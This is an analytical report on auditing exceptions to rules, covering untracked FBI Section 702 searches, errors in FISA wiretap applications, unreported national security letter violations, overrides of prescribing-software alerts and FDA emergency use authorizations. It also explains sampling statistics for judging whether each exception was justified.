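Use of one narrow exception grew while the total number of searches stayed low. In 2024 Congress banned searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, except to avert serious harm or to meet a legal duty to preserve or hand over evidence. Searches for information about Americans to meet disclosure duties in court cases rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025. ODNI says the number of these searches depends on the number and kind of cases, which is plausible. The same table lists 114 such searches in 2024 whose results FBI users opened, one more than they ran. A search from late 2023 might account for the difference, but this should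 be explained alongside the published count.

### The searches that nobody logged

In August 2024, four months after Congress ordered a review of every search for an American, the National Security Division learned of searches that nobody was reviewing. Agents made them with an "advanced filter function" in the FBI's main search system. An agent who had called up a foreign target's communications could open a list of the people in contact with that target, choose one and read that person's messages. The fullest account is in Just Security, by writers who want Congress to require a warrant for these searches.

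If the agent chose an American, the result was much the same as typing that person's e-mail address into the search box, at least for messages exchanged with that target. But the FBI didn't treat using the filter as a search, so it didn't count these uses, the Justice Department didn't audit them, and agents probably didn't get a lawyer's approval or write down their reasons.

The division notified the surveillance court, then spent several months evaluating whether using the filter counted as a search. The filter stayed available until early 2025. It is unclear how long agents had been using it before August 2024. The division told the court that it lacked the historical data to work out whether the searches had been proper. The published counts for 2024 and 2025 are therefore too low by an unknown amount, and earlier ones may be too. Some of the increase in 2025 may be searches that agents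 used to make with the filter and now make in the search box, where the software logs them.

The court renewed the program in March 2025 and again in March 2026. CyberScoop reports that in its latest annual opinion the court objected to the filtering systems and held that using one to look for information on Americans counts as a search. The Trump administration plans to appeal. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had already taken the same view. Its 2025 report has a heading that says the filtering tool "Generated Queries that Were Not Tracked by the FBI".

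The best argument for leaving the filter out of the count is that it doesn't retrieve anything. The FBI's procedures define a query as the use of terms to retrieve Section 702 data from an FBI system. By the time an agent applies the filter, the system has already retrieved the target's messages and the agent is allowed to read all of them, so on this view the filter only saves scrolling. The FBI's internal auditors also list sorting and "certain filtering" among the things a user does after a query.

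This describes the software reasonably well but misses the purpose of the rule. Congress required reasons and approval because an agent who searches for a particular American is doing more than reading a foreigner's communications. That is equally true whether the agent types the American's name or selects it from a list. The defense has some force regarding harm, since a filtered search reaches only messages with targets whose communications the agent has already called up. That would be a good reason to ease the approval rule, though a poor one for keeping no log of these searches.

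Searches made with the filter were missing from the log, so having more reviewers read the log would not have revealed the filter. Someone has to test the software, for example by running a known search through every function and checking whether it appears in the log. Logs of AI safeguard overrides will need the same kind of check.

### What 98.6% leaves out

Supporters of the program often cite its compliance rate. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes a Wall Street Journal editorial that puts it at 98.6% "by the most conservative estimate". That rate comes from the National Security Division's review of about 9,089 searches for Americans between April 20, 2024 and April 20, 2025. The search count is higher than the 5,518 for the 2024 reporting year partly because the two periods differ, and it may also include duplicates.

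The division found that 127 of the 9,089 searches broke a rule. In 59 of these, the agent had adequate grounds but had skipped a required step, usually the lawyer's approval. The other 68 failed the legal standard for a search. In 37 of them the agent had mistyped the search term, and in 13 the agent had searched more broadly than planned or approved. In the remaining 18, about one in 500 of all the searches, the agent lacked sufficient facts.

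The estimate is conservative in that it counts typing errors as violations. Other evidence also suggests that the logged searches have improved. The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and to less than 1% in the year after the 2024 law. This comparison is rough because the reviewers worked from samples in the earlier years. The FBI's internal auditors, who used their own samples and included other surveillance data, found that compliance with the standard rose from 82% to 96% between two audits covering 2020 to early 2022.

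In another respect the estimate isn't conservative at all. It is an appropriateness rate, and such a rate covers only the searches that someone reviewed. For most of the same twelve months, agents could also use the filter. Nobody knows how many times they used it to look for an American, but simple arithmetic shows how much the answer matters:

| Searches missing from the log | Followed every rule | Met the legal standard, if none of the missing ones did | Met the legal standard, if all of the missing ones did |
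|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 88.8% | 89.4% | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 46.9% | 47.3% | 99.6% |

The second column assumes that every missing search broke at least one rule, which is fair if agents neither got approval nor recorded a reason. The last two columns differ widely because a search can be well founded even if nobody wrote down why, and without the historical data we can't tell which column is more accurate. So the 98.6% is good evidence about how agents behave when they use the search box, but it can't support a claim about all FBI searches for Americans.

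Mislabeling is a smaller source of missed searches. The full review covers only searches that agents mark as being for Americans. The division also checked 11,165 searches marked as foreign and found that 66 of them, or 0.6%, were really for Americans. One user working from outdated guidance made 37 of the 66 mistakes. At that overall rate, every 10,000 searches marked as foreign would include about 60 for Americans. The problem was far worse in 2021, when agents mislabeled more than 60,000 searches. Over 90% of these were searches for Americans that were not marked as such.

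Auditors can estimate how many U.S.-person searches a count misses, with little work, by checking a sample of the searches labeled foreign. This works here because the log includes those searches, but it could not have caught use of the filter, which the log did not record.

### Penalties and the fear of "FISA jail"

In June 2023 the FBI introduced its FISA Query Accountability Procedures, which set out what happens to employees who break the search rules. Suspected intentional or reckless misuse is referred to the Inspection Division, which investigates misconduct. For other violations, FBI lawyers look into the search and a senior official decides whether the employee was negligent. After a first finding of negligence, the employee loses access until they have retrained. After a second within 24 months, a lawyer must approve all of the employee's searches for two weeks to a year. After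 a third, the employee may lose access permanently. Since July 2024 the person who approved the search can also face consequences.

By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. It had referred one employee to the Inspection Division over searches about members of the media that the employee had not marked as sensitive. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that no employee had been found negligent twice. Most of the cases involved typing errors and similar slips. But one of the six negligent employees had labeled an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a justification. The search itself met the legal standard, which suggests that people will sometimes falsify a log just to avoid filling it in.

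The penalties were mild and rare, but several witnesses had heard colleagues speak of "FISA jail". Some cases took months to decide. Witnesses also described "audit fatigue", because two offices were checking the same searches and could both follow up with questions. They believed some agents had decided that the "juice is not worth the squeeze" and stopped running searches they should have run. Several FBI and Justice Department officials worried that the bureau could miss a serious threat as a result.

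The evidence that employees are reluctant to search is secondhand, because those interviewed reported reluctance only in others. One mid-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all Section 702 searches, including searches for foreigners, since June 2023. Staff there told the inspectors that the work was manageable and that agents liked the "top cover" of having a record made at the time. ODNI itself, however, gives "individual caution" as one reason the 2025 count stayed low. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people searched the data in the year after the 2024 law, making roughly four to six searches for Americans each, which is not much for people whose job is to investigate national security threats.

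Auditors cannot tell from the log whether agents are passing up justified searches, because a search that an agent decides against leaves no entry. They would have to start from the investigations instead. Reviewers could take a random sample of open cases, decide from the files which ones justified a search for an American, and only then check whether anybody had run one. If agents had passed up many justified searches since 2023 but few before, the worry would be well founded. Without a study like this, critics can keep calling every fall in the count a success while officials keep calling it a danger.

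Just Security proposes moving the decision to the courts. It argues that agents would no longer have a reason to be too cautious, because the worst result of a failed application would be a refusal. This seems too hopeful, since agents who find a form and a lawyer's approval too much trouble would probably feel the same about applying to a judge. The article also argues that the government's old objection, that warrants would overwhelm the courts, is weaker at several thousand searches a year than it was at 200,000. That is a fair point if only logged searches are counted.

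### The law at the end of 2026

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after its renewal lost Democratic support over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to lead the intelligence agencies. Collection has continued under existing court orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that these orders remain in force until they expire and that the surveillance court still oversees them. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. In early December, Congress was still considering whether to restore the law through the annual defense bill and whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans.

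Under the 2024 law, the Justice Department's duty to review every search would end earlier, on April 20, 2026, or sooner still if the FBI could show it had its own auditing process. Congress passed two short extensions of Section 702 in the spring of 2026, which may have moved that date. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had urged the National Security Division to keep reviewing every search for an American. The obvious replacement, the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, had more than a dozen vacancies and had lost its assistant director in April 2025. Division staff thought it lacked the expertise to take over. If the division stopped in April 2026, the FBI could search the data for Americans for almost eleven months without the review that produced the 98.6% figure.

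## Judging whether each exception was justified: file audits and reviewed samples

The 98.6% compliance rate for FBI searches came from reviewers who checked every logged search for an American. Few programs can afford that, and a log entry holds little beyond what the person using the exception typed in. To find out whether an exception was justified, reviewers usually have to take a smaller number of cases and open the files behind them. The work has five steps:

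1. Write down the standard that a justified exception must meet.
2. Draw a sample of cases, preferably at random.
3. Open each file and compare the evidence in it with the stated grounds.
4. Grade each fault by how serious it is.
5. Have a second person grade the same cases separately, and measure how often the two agree.

### Twenty-nine wiretap applications

When the FBI applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap an American, the court hears only the government. The target can rarely challenge the order later, so the judge depends on the FBI to get its facts right. Applications must be "scrupulously accurate". In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications, and the FBI responded the next year with the Woods Procedures. For each application, the agent on the case must build a "Woods File" with a document to support every factual statement.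 The agent and a supervisor then sign a form confirming that the support is there.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) reported significant errors or omissions in all four applications it had examined from the FBI's investigation of members of the Trump campaign. The Department concluded that at least two of the four had lacked probable cause. All four targeted the same person in a very unusual case, so the office began a larger audit to learn whether the problem was wider. It published the final report as *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021).

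The auditors visited eight field offices and chose 29 of the more than 700 applications on Americans that those offices had submitted over five years. They tried to trace each factual statement to a document in the Woods File. They did not look for support elsewhere, search for facts that the agent had left out, or judge whether an error mattered.

Horowitz (2020), the inspector general at the time, reported the first results in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The FBI could not find four of the 29 files, and for three of those it did not know whether a file had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application and about 65 in the worst one.

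The court then ordered the Justice Department to determine which errors were material, meaning that they could have influenced the finding of probable cause. FBI lawyers in the eight offices went through the 29 applications again and searched other FBI records for the missing support. Attorneys in the Department's National Security Division graded the results:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Statement differs from its source document | 93 |
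| Wrong date | 42 |
| Typographical error | 38 |
| No supporting document anywhere | 17 |
| Wrong source named | 15 |
| Material error | 4 |
| **All errors reported to the court** | **209** |
| Support missing or weak in the Woods File, but found in other FBI records | 209 |

In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers*, from August 2020, Demers was pleased that the review had uncovered "only two material errors", neither of which invalidated a wiretap. In October the Department told the court about two more, bringing the total to four.

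The defense has some merit. The Jacksonville Free Press cites a sworn statement by the FBI's acting general counsel that the 29 applications contained more than 6,700 factual assertions. On that basis, about 3% of the assertions were wrong or unsupported, and about one in 1,700 was materially wrong. Half of the problems were statements that the FBI could support but had documented badly.

A judge approves a wiretap application as a whole, and each wiretap is one exception to the rule, so the share of faulty applications seems to measure the quality of the exceptions better than the share of faulty assertions. Of the 29 applications, 27 contained at least one error, and three (about 10%) contained a material error.

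### How serious each error was

If auditors don't grade errors by severity, a misspelled word and a false statement about someone's sympathies each count as one error. One application stated that the target had expressed support for an organization but left out evidence that the target had said so to provoke the police. Another described a target as supporting a specific group, when the file showed support for a cause. The Department graded both errors as material.

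Other grades are harder to accept. One application listed a target as returning from a country that posed a counterintelligence threat, but according to the document in the file, the target was returning from a country on a different continent. The Department graded this error as non-material, which may be correct if the rest of the evidence was strong. But *Justice Department Completes Review of Errors in FISA Applications* (Gordon, 2020) points out that the Department blacked out its reasoning in the published filing, so outsiders can't check the grade.

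The Department was reviewing its own applications, and the FBI described its own errors to the press. In July 2020 the FBI said that the 201 non-material errors known by then included misspelled words and slightly wrong dates. DOJ OIG found that 124 of them were neither typographical errors nor wrong dates.

The routine reviews before the audit had been even more lenient. Horowitz's staff read 34 reports in which FBI and Department lawyers had checked 42 applications. The reports listed about 390 issues and graded none of them as material. At the rate in the court-ordered review (four in 209), about seven would have been material. The comparison is rough, since agents may have cleared up some of the 390 later. But FBI lawyers had found about 250 of these issues and did not refer them to the Department's attorneys, who were responsible for deciding which issues were material.

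Field offices also knew in advance which application the reviewers would check, and had time to collect documents for it. The Department of Justice defends this in its *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020* (2020), arguing that it shows whether the facts presented to the court were accurate. That is reasonable, but a review with advance notice can't show whether anyone checked the facts before the judge signed, which was the purpose of the Woods Procedures. The National Security Division has since stopped giving advance notice.

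The FBI cases suggest a scale with four grades:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor record | The statement is true, but its supporting document is not in the file |
| Error that could not have changed the decision | The application gives the wrong month for a review of records |
| Error that could have changed the decision | The application omits that the target was trying to provoke the police |
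| No adequate grounds | At least two of the four applications in the 2019 report |

An auditor should publish the number of cases at each grade, because a single total can rise when reviewers become stricter about typing errors and can fall even as the worst cases become more common.

### What a sample can support

Suppose reviewers draw *n* cases at random and a share *p* of them fail. The usual 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole population is

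*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If reviewers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. The Boston prescribers' overrides were justified in 85 of 289 cases, so the formula gives 29.4% plus or minus 5.3 points, or roughly 24% to 35%.

The formula works badly for small samples and for shares near zero. If no cases fail, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the reviewers had proved that there were no faults. The Wilson interval is better, and contains every true share for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors. For three faulty applications in 29, it runs from 3.6% to 26.4%. The FBI submitted 3,399 applications on Americans in those five years, so a random sample with this result would be compatible with between about 120 and 900 materially faulty applications.

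The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgment, to see a variety of cases, rather than at random, and DOJ OIG warns that the results can't be projected to other applications. A confidence interval accounts for chance in sampling but can't correct for how the auditors chose the cases. Some of the applications also concerned the same person and repeated the same errors, so the 29 provide less information than 29 separate cases would.

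After the audit began, the FBI looked for every Woods File since January 2015, which gives one way to see how far off such a sample can be. At least 183 of about 7,100 files (2.6%) were missing or incomplete. In the sample, four of 29 (14%) were missing, and the Wilson interval for that rate starts at 5.5%. Either the sample was not typical or the FBI's search overlooked many gaps. The second explanation is quite possible, because DOJ OIG describes 183 as a minimum. The FBI told the court that it had accounted for 100% of the files, but that figure included files that field offices had only just reconstructed.

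The Department concluded that none of the errors in the 29 applications undermined the finding of probable cause, but a sample with no invalid applications can still come from a population that has some. If a share *p* of all applications is invalid, the chance that *n* random ones are all valid is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 29 applications, the limit is about 10%. So even if the sample had been random, as many as 340 of the 3,399 applications could have been invalid.

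| Clean cases in a random sample | Highest fault rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 29 | About 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three hundred clean files are therefore compatible with one bad exception in a hundred. If people use the exception 10,000 times a year, that rate would mean 100 bad cases a year. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every fault in the files they read, and the limit doubles if they notice only half.

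Rare but serious cases need a stratified sample, in which reviewers divide the cases into groups, or strata, and sample each group separately. Suppose an agency sends out 10,000 demands for records, 100 of which concern journalists. A random sample of 300 would contain about three of those, and there is a 5% chance that it would contain none. With a stratified sample, the reviewers might read all 100 demands about journalists and a random 200 of the other 9,900.

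Suppose 10 of the 100 files fail, and four of the 200. The fault rates are then 10% and 2%. To get the overall rate, the reviewers weight each group by its real share of the total: 1% × 10% + 99% × 2% = 2.1%. Dividing the 14 failures by the 300 files would give 4.7%, more than twice as much. The Boston researchers oversampled the heaviest overriders, but reweighting would barely change their result because frequent overriders did about as well as the rest.

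All of this requires labeling the sensitive cases before drawing the sample. The FBI's "sensitive" field for searches about politicians and journalists could serve as that label, to the extent that agents fill it in correctly.

### Violations that nobody reported

Sampling files is expensive, but relying on people to report their own mistakes can miss a lot, as an audit of national security letters shows. The FBI uses these letters to demand phone, bank or credit records from companies without asking a judge. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the heads of the FBI's field offices sign them and lowered the legal threshold. According to FBI data, the number of requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 56,000 in 2004.

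FBI employees had 14 days to report a possible violation to the bureau's lawyers, who decided whether to pass it on to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board. From 2003 through 2005, employees reported 26 possible violations involving national security letters. For DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of National Security* (2007), auditors read 77 case files at four field offices, containing 293 letters from the same three years. They found 22 possible violations that nobody had reported, in 17 of the files.

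The FBI sent about 44,000 letters in terrorism and counterintelligence cases in that period, so the sample covered less than 1% of them. Even so, it contained almost as many violations as the whole bureau had reported. Reviewers found violations in 7.5% of the sampled letters. At that rate there would have been about 3,300 nationwide, and the FBI would have reported fewer than one in a hundred.

That estimate is uncertain because the auditors again chose the files by judgment and the violations were concentrated in a few cases. DOJ OIG had no reason to think the four offices were worse than others, but it concluded only that a "significant number" of violations had gone unreported. Even if the true rate were a tenth of the rate in the sample, the FBI would have missed more than nine violations out of ten.

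6abc's *Audit finds more FBI privacy abuses* reports 48 violations from 2003 to 2005, evidently by adding the two counts, 26 and 22. The total is not meaningful because one count covers the whole country and the other covers 77 files.

To report a violation, an employee has to notice it, recognize that it breaks a rule and be willing to speak up. The auditors found no intentional violations, which suggests that most unreported violations were missed or not recognized as violations. In 19 of the 26 self-reported cases, a company had sent too much information or records on the wrong person, an error that an agent can notice on opening the reply. But in the sample, half of the violations were requests that did not comply with the law they relied on. Agents confused two provisions on credit records, for example, and an agent who believes that a letter is lawful sees no reason to report it. The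 FBI did not issue comprehensive guidance on what to report until November 2006, more than five years after the Patriot Act.

For the same reason, a rise in self-reported violations may mean that people are breaking more rules, or that training has taught them to recognize violations they used to overlook. Repeating the file audit would show which explanation is right.

The violations also varied in severity. Ten of the 22 were mistakes by the companies, such as sending phone records for a longer period than the FBI had asked for. In seven others, the paperwork was wrong but the FBI was entitled to the records. The violations in the sample that DOJ OIG ranked among the most serious were two letters, both from one investigation, that demanded full credit reports in a counterintelligence case, when the law allowed such demands only in terrorism cases. The Civic Research Institute's *Inspector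 General Faults FBI’s Use of National Security Letters* (2007) notes that 60% of the files contained at least one breach of the FBI's internal control policies. The share of bad files among the same 77 is therefore 60% if any breach of internal policy counts, 22% if only the violations count, and about 1% if only the two credit report letters count.

The auditors drew their sample from case files, where they found 17% more letters than the FBI's tracking database had recorded for the same cases. A sample drawn from the database could not have included the unrecorded letters.

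Even the case files would not have led the auditors to every request. A unit at FBI headquarters had obtained phone records with at least 739 "exigent letters", which were not national security letters. These letters typically cited an emergency and stated that the FBI had already submitted subpoenas to federal prosecutors. The auditors drew 88 of the letters at random, examined the documents for the first 25, and could not confirm the statement about subpoenas for any of the 25. By the rule of three, the FBI could probably have backed up that statement for no more than about 12% of the letters. A small random sample can be a strong test of a claim that something always happens.

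### When reviewers disagree

An audit's findings depend on who judges the errors, and FBI offices often disagreed with the wiretap audit. In 30 cases, field staff decided that a problem the auditors had found was not an error, but the Department's attorneys later ruled that it was. One of these was a material omission that the field office had dismissed as "subjective". Another office complained that agents were putting their effort into "picture perfect Woods binders" instead of the facts that mattered. Its concern about priorities was reasonable, but an office that decides for itself which facts matter will sometimes miss a material one.

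The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two reviewers grade the same way. This can be misleading when almost everything passes. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 files, and each passes 90 and fails 10. If they pass the same 83 files and fail the same three, they agree on 86 of the 100. But they agree on only three of the 17 files that at least one of them failed.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

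κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each pass 90% of files at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The Boston reviewers' "almost perfect" agreement means a kappa above 0.8 on the usual scale. Their written criteria probably helped. When kappa is low, the first thing to check is whether the standard is too vague.

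We can't calculate a kappa from the 30 FBI disagreements without a full table of how both sides graded every case, but the disagreements were not harmless.

High agreement can also be worthless if the reviewers do not work separately. The agent and the supervisor both sign every completed Woods Form, so on paper they always agreed that every fact had support. But the auditors generally found no trace of the supervisor's work except the signature. Since July 2021, the FBI has required supervisors to compare each statement with its document. Agents must also mark the statements that need support, for instance by numbering them, which gives future auditors a count of the facts to check.

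### Alerts that fire too often

Hospital researchers judge not only whether a physician had good grounds for overriding an alert in prescribing software, but also whether the alert itself was appropriate. People who have dismissed many pointless warnings tend to stop reading them. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, consider this alert fatigue unavoidable when a few useful alerts arrive among many irrelevant ones.

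An example with invented numbers shows how easily this happens. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then shows about 509 alerts, of which nine are real. A doctor who overrides every alert without reading it will be right 98% of the time but will miss all nine dangerous prescriptions that the software caught.

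People who override alerts carelessly get a higher appropriateness rate when more of the alerts are unjustified. Reviewers who graded that doctor's overrides would find 98% of them appropriate and might conclude that the doctor was careful. Reviewers should therefore also report how many of the justified alerts people obeyed, which in this example is none.

In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in England and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts. An observer can notice things that a log can't show, such as whether someone paused to read. But people may take more care when a researcher is watching, so the usual override rate could be higher.

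Multiplying the override rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate gives the number of inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts. This was about 55 in the Boston practices and about 10 in the intensive care study in Poly and colleagues' review, even though the intensive care staff overrode a larger share of alerts. The two research teams used different criteria, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

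The Boston result also doesn't fit the simplest explanation of alert fatigue. Reviewers judged 70% of the overrides there unjustified, which implies that most of the kidney warnings prescribers dismissed were worth heeding. Fatigue could still be the cause if other, less useful alerts had taught prescribers to click through all of them. In that case, a badly tuned safeguard can weaken a good one that appears in the same window.

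Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to different kinds of alerts. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* covers 11,350 serious alerts that staff overrode at a hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, in late 2020. Staff were most likely to respond appropriately to allergy alerts, which made up only 2% of the total. They were significantly less likely to do so for dose alerts, which made up 41%. This pattern would fit the idea that frequent alerts wear people down, but it doesn't prove it, because an allergy may simply be easier to judge than a dose.

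To separate a bad safeguard from a bad override, reviewers have to grade both. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, set out to do this at a Saudi academic medical center, assessing whether the software should have shown each alert as well as whether the override was appropriate. Park and colleagues likewise graded both the alerts and the physicians' responses. The two grades call for different remedies:

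| | Override justified | Override not justified |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert justified** | Keep the alert and record the reason for the exception | Retrain or restrict the person |
| **Alert not justified** | Fix the alert | Check the criteria, since the two grades probably conflict |

If most cases fall in the bottom left cell, stricter approval of overrides would only add work. Removing the false alarms would leave fewer overrides to review and give people more reason to read the remaining alerts.

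## Emergency authorizations and waivers: late approval, renewal and expiry

The FBI's wiretap auditors could ask for a file that agents should have put together before a judge approved the wiretap. In an emergency, though, the file often comes after the action, so an auditor has to check whether the paperwork ever arrived, whether the emergency was real, and whether the exception ended when the emergency did.

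The US emergency use authorization for medical products is a good place to start because most of the decisions are public.

### The legal test

Before a new medical device goes on sale, FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration, normally asks whether there is a "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". An emergency use authorization (EUA) allows an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, on weaker evidence. It usually takes three decisions:

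1. The secretary of health, homeland security or defense determines that there is an emergency or threat, or a significant potential for one.
2. The health secretary declares that this justifies emergency authorizations for a class of products, such as diagnostic tests.
3. FDA decides on each product. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the disease must be serious or life-threatening, and it must be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective. Its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

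FDA still decides whether to grant an emergency use authorization (EUA) before anyone uses the product, but the standard for effectiveness is only that the product "may be effective," so much of the proof comes later.

*Public Health Emergency Determinations to Support an Emergency Use Authorization*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), explains that FDA can authorize a product before an emergency happens if there is a significant potential for one. Congress added this flexibility in 2013. It makes sense for stockpiling, but it is much harder to tell when a potential emergency is over than when an actual one is.

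The 2013 law also ended the rule that a declaration lapsed after one year unless the secretary renewed it. A declaration now lasts until the secretary ends it, so nobody has to decide each year whether the exception is still needed, and an auditor has no yearly renewal file to read.

### The letter and its conditions

FDA grants an emergency use authorization in a letter to the applicant and posts the letter with fact sheets for doctors and patients. The scope can be very narrow. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products*, doctors may give Gohibic to hospitalized adults with Covid-19 only if treatment begins within 48 hours of starting mechanical ventilation or artificial lung support. A reviewer could quickly check these conditions against a patient's chart.

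The letter also sets conditions. The statute requires these to include, as far as practicable, telling patients that the product has only emergency authorization and that they may refuse it, and monitoring and reporting harmful effects. FDA can add conditions later. In September 2021 it told makers of many Covid-19 tests to monitor new viral mutations and warn users if a mutation might affect the results. In November 2022 it revised the authorizations of all antigen tests, which detect viral proteins, because new data showed that repeat testing after a negative result was more accurate.

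Revision can also narrow an exception. FDA reissued the EUA letter for the antiviral Paxlovid ten times between March 2022 and March 2024. It approved the drug for adults in May 2023, so the EUA now covers only high-risk patients aged 12 to 17. Readers can follow these changes because FDA dates each new letter, but most records of exceptions don't allow this.

FDA may revoke an EUA if the emergency has ended, if the product no longer meets the legal test, or if public health requires it for another reason. The law requires the agency to review each EUA "periodically" but sets no interval.

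FDA must also publish a notice of each authorization, termination and revocation, with its reasons, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability*. For ten drugs and vaccines whose dates appear in FDA's lists and a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the median gap between authorization and notice was 53 days. It ranged from 32 days for Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine to 125 for the anti-inflammatory drug Kineret. The delay matters less because FDA also posts the letters on its website. But the website is not a permanent record, and its archive of revoked and terminated authorizations carries a warning that some information may no longer be available.

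### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 28, 2020, FDA authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and its relative chloroquine for Covid-19 at the request of another government agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). The authorization covered only drugs from the national stockpile, and only for hospitalized adults and adolescents weighing at least 50 kilograms who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence consisted mainly of laboratory experiments and reports on small numbers of patients, without proper controls.

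The emergency was real, and the paperwork was completed before the drug was used, but it is doubtful that the evidence met even the low legal standard. President Trump had publicly promoted the drug, and Rick Bright, BARDA's director at the time, later alleged that officials had pressed for much wider access and that the hospital-only authorization was a compromise.

On April 24, FDA warned of serious heart rhythm problems in patients taking the drugs. In early June, British researchers running a large randomized trial announced that hydroxychloroquine had not helped. *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2020) later reported that 27.0% of the 1,561 patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 who received usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a worthwhile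 benefit unlikely.

FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, after BARDA asked it to. FDA concluded that the drugs were unlikely to be effective against Covid-19 and that their possible benefits no longer outweighed their risks. The decision was easy to explain because the drugs had needed to meet criteria on both points in March.

FDA ended the exception after 79 days, which is fast for a government agency. But treating patients under the EUA produced little of the evidence needed to judge the drug. That evidence came from a trial in another country. If the trial had started two months later, the authorization would probably have lasted longer, and FDA's own records would not have shown a problem. An emergency exception granted on weak evidence should include a plan for getting better evidence.

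A count of patients treated under the EUA would also have missed the many who received hydroxychloroquine without any emergency authorization. The drug was already on the market, and American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use.

### Antibody tests on the market before review

The reversal was complete for antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection. On March 16, 2020, FDA let companies start selling them without an authorization if they validated their own tests, notified FDA and included a warning that the agency had not reviewed the test.

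By May 4, FDA had authorized 12 antibody tests, and the developers of more than 200 others had applied or were discussing an application. That day the agency changed its policy and gave commercial manufacturers ten business days to apply. It also set minimum standards of 90% sensitivity (the share of past infections a test detects) and 95% specificity (the share of people who had not had the virus who test negative).

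Even a test that barely met these standards could mislead people while infections were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have had the virus. The test identifies 45 of them but also gives a positive result to about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the people told they have antibodies don't have them. Many of the early tests may have been worse, and buyers could not tell which.

FDA made mistakes in its own reviews too. It authorized a rapid test from Chembio on April 14 and revoked the authorization on June 16, after an independent evaluation found more false results than the label indicated.

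In *The FDA's Experience with Covid-19 Antibody Tests*, two FDA officials, Shuren and Stenzel (2021), called the March 2020 policy flawed and wrote that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have allowed the tests on the market without review. They had a reasonable case at the time, though, because laboratories were short of tests of every kind, and antibody tests were meant more for studying the spread of the virus than for diagnosing patients. The mistake was to let sales begin without a deadline for the review that was supposed to follow, and FDA set one seven weeks later.

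On April 28, 2020, FDA tried to speed up review by issuing an "umbrella" authorization for any antibody test that passed an independent government evaluation and met its other criteria. FDA had added no tests to the authorization when it revoked it on July 21, according to the agency's *In Vitro Diagnostics Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs)*. A count of grants would include this authorization, although no product was ever sold under it.

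RAPS's *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs* reports that FDA has since issued final guidance for future emergencies on how manufacturers should validate tests for new pathogens and submit the data. The guidance calls for less testing, but it is better to set testing expectations before an outbreak than during one.

### What is still in force in 2026

FDA's lists for 2026 show more than 260 authorizations in the categories below. The real total is higher, because the table leaves out ventilators, masks and several other products. The count is also approximate, because the lists date from different months and FDA occasionally revokes a few authorizations. In January 2026, for example, it published *Revocation of Two Authorizations of Emergency Use of In Vitro Diagnostic Devices* (2026).

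| Product | In force | Oldest still in force | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 antibody and immune-response tests | 71 | April 2020 | December 26, 2026 |
| Covid-19 antigen tests | 74 | May 2020 | December 26, 2026 |
| Covid-19 molecular tests | More than 100 | February 2020 | December 26, 2026 |
| Covid-19 drugs | 6 | November 2020 | June 29, 2027 |
| Ebola tests | 8 | August 2014 | None |
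| H7N9 bird flu tests | 3 | April 2013 | None |
| MERS tests | 2 | June 2013 | None |

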